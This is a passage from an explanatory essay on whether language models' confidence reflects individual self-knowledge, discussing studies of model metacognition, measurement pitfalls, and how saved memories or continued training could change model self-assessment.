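A model's confidence may reflect its own knowledge or only how difficult the question is for models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict whether they could answer questions before attempting them. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer.

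When two models gave opposite judgements about whether they could answer a question, the one with the positive judgement was hardly more likely to do better. The correlation was 0.037, and it disappeared when the two models were about equally accurate overall. Claude 3 Haiku's own judgements, repeated 20 times per question, predicted its right answers with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the average judgement of all the models. For GPT-4o the gap was much smaller, with 0.73 for its own judgements and 0.75 for the average.

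This is the best evidence for the objection, but it has limits. Each comparison between models used a single yes-or-no judgement. The questions came from a reading test but were asked without its passages, which probably made some of them ambiguous. Moran and Whiting also excluded judgements that a model reaches by trying the problem first, although a person who wonders whether she knows a capital city may well check by trying to recall it. They tested no people, either. Koriat's participants were more confident in popular answers, so a large part of human confidence is also shared, and only the same test on people could show how much is individual.

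A model's low confidence can be a useful warning that a question is hard, but when two models of similar accuracy disagree, their stated confidence is a poor way to choose between them.

#### Measures that don't transfer

Even a purely behavioural comparison needs a measure that suits the task. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) initially applied a standard measure from human research, which divides a person's ability to judge their own answers by their ability at the task. The measure requires a choice between two alternatives, but the study used open questions. To apply it anyway, the study calculated both abilities from the same table of right and wrong answers, so the ratio came out near 1 whatever the model did.

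The paper's revised version withdraws that analysis and reports that the automatic scoring had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers because they appeared inside longer sentences. The corrections changed the ranking of the models.

"Metamemory" is a reasonable word for how well a model's confidence predicts its own recall, as long as readers don't take it to imply experience or privileged access. It fits less well for judgements about earlier recall. A person who says she never remembered something before may be wrong, but she is judging her own past. A model ordinarily keeps nothing from earlier conversations, so in a new one it has no earlier recall to judge.

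### Saved memories and continued training

Software can change this by saving notes from one conversation and adding them to the next. A model could then check its notes to find out whether it had answered a question before. With a complete record, it could do better than Arnold and Lindsay's students, who often forgot within minutes that they had already recalled something. If the software saved only some notes, a missing entry would be weak evidence that the question was new to the model.

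Saved notes could also make errors last. Gemma 3 12B became overconfident when it saw its own first answer, and a saved mistake might make a model overconfident in every later conversation. After a delay, the models that Ranjan and colleagues tested often attributed their own words to someone else. A model might therefore mistake its own saved guess for something the user said, unless each note included its source.

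Continued training would bring models closer to people, because using a model could then change the information stored in its weights. If developers trained a model on its own conversations, a wrong answer it had often repeated might become easier to retrieve and seem better established, as a rehearsed memory does in a person. Researchers could then test the earlier model only if someone had kept a copy of its weights.

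Copies trained on different conversations would also become less alike, so their agreement might be stronger evidence, though the gain could be small. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five different models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than with teams of a single model, and no mixture did better than the most accurate model alone.
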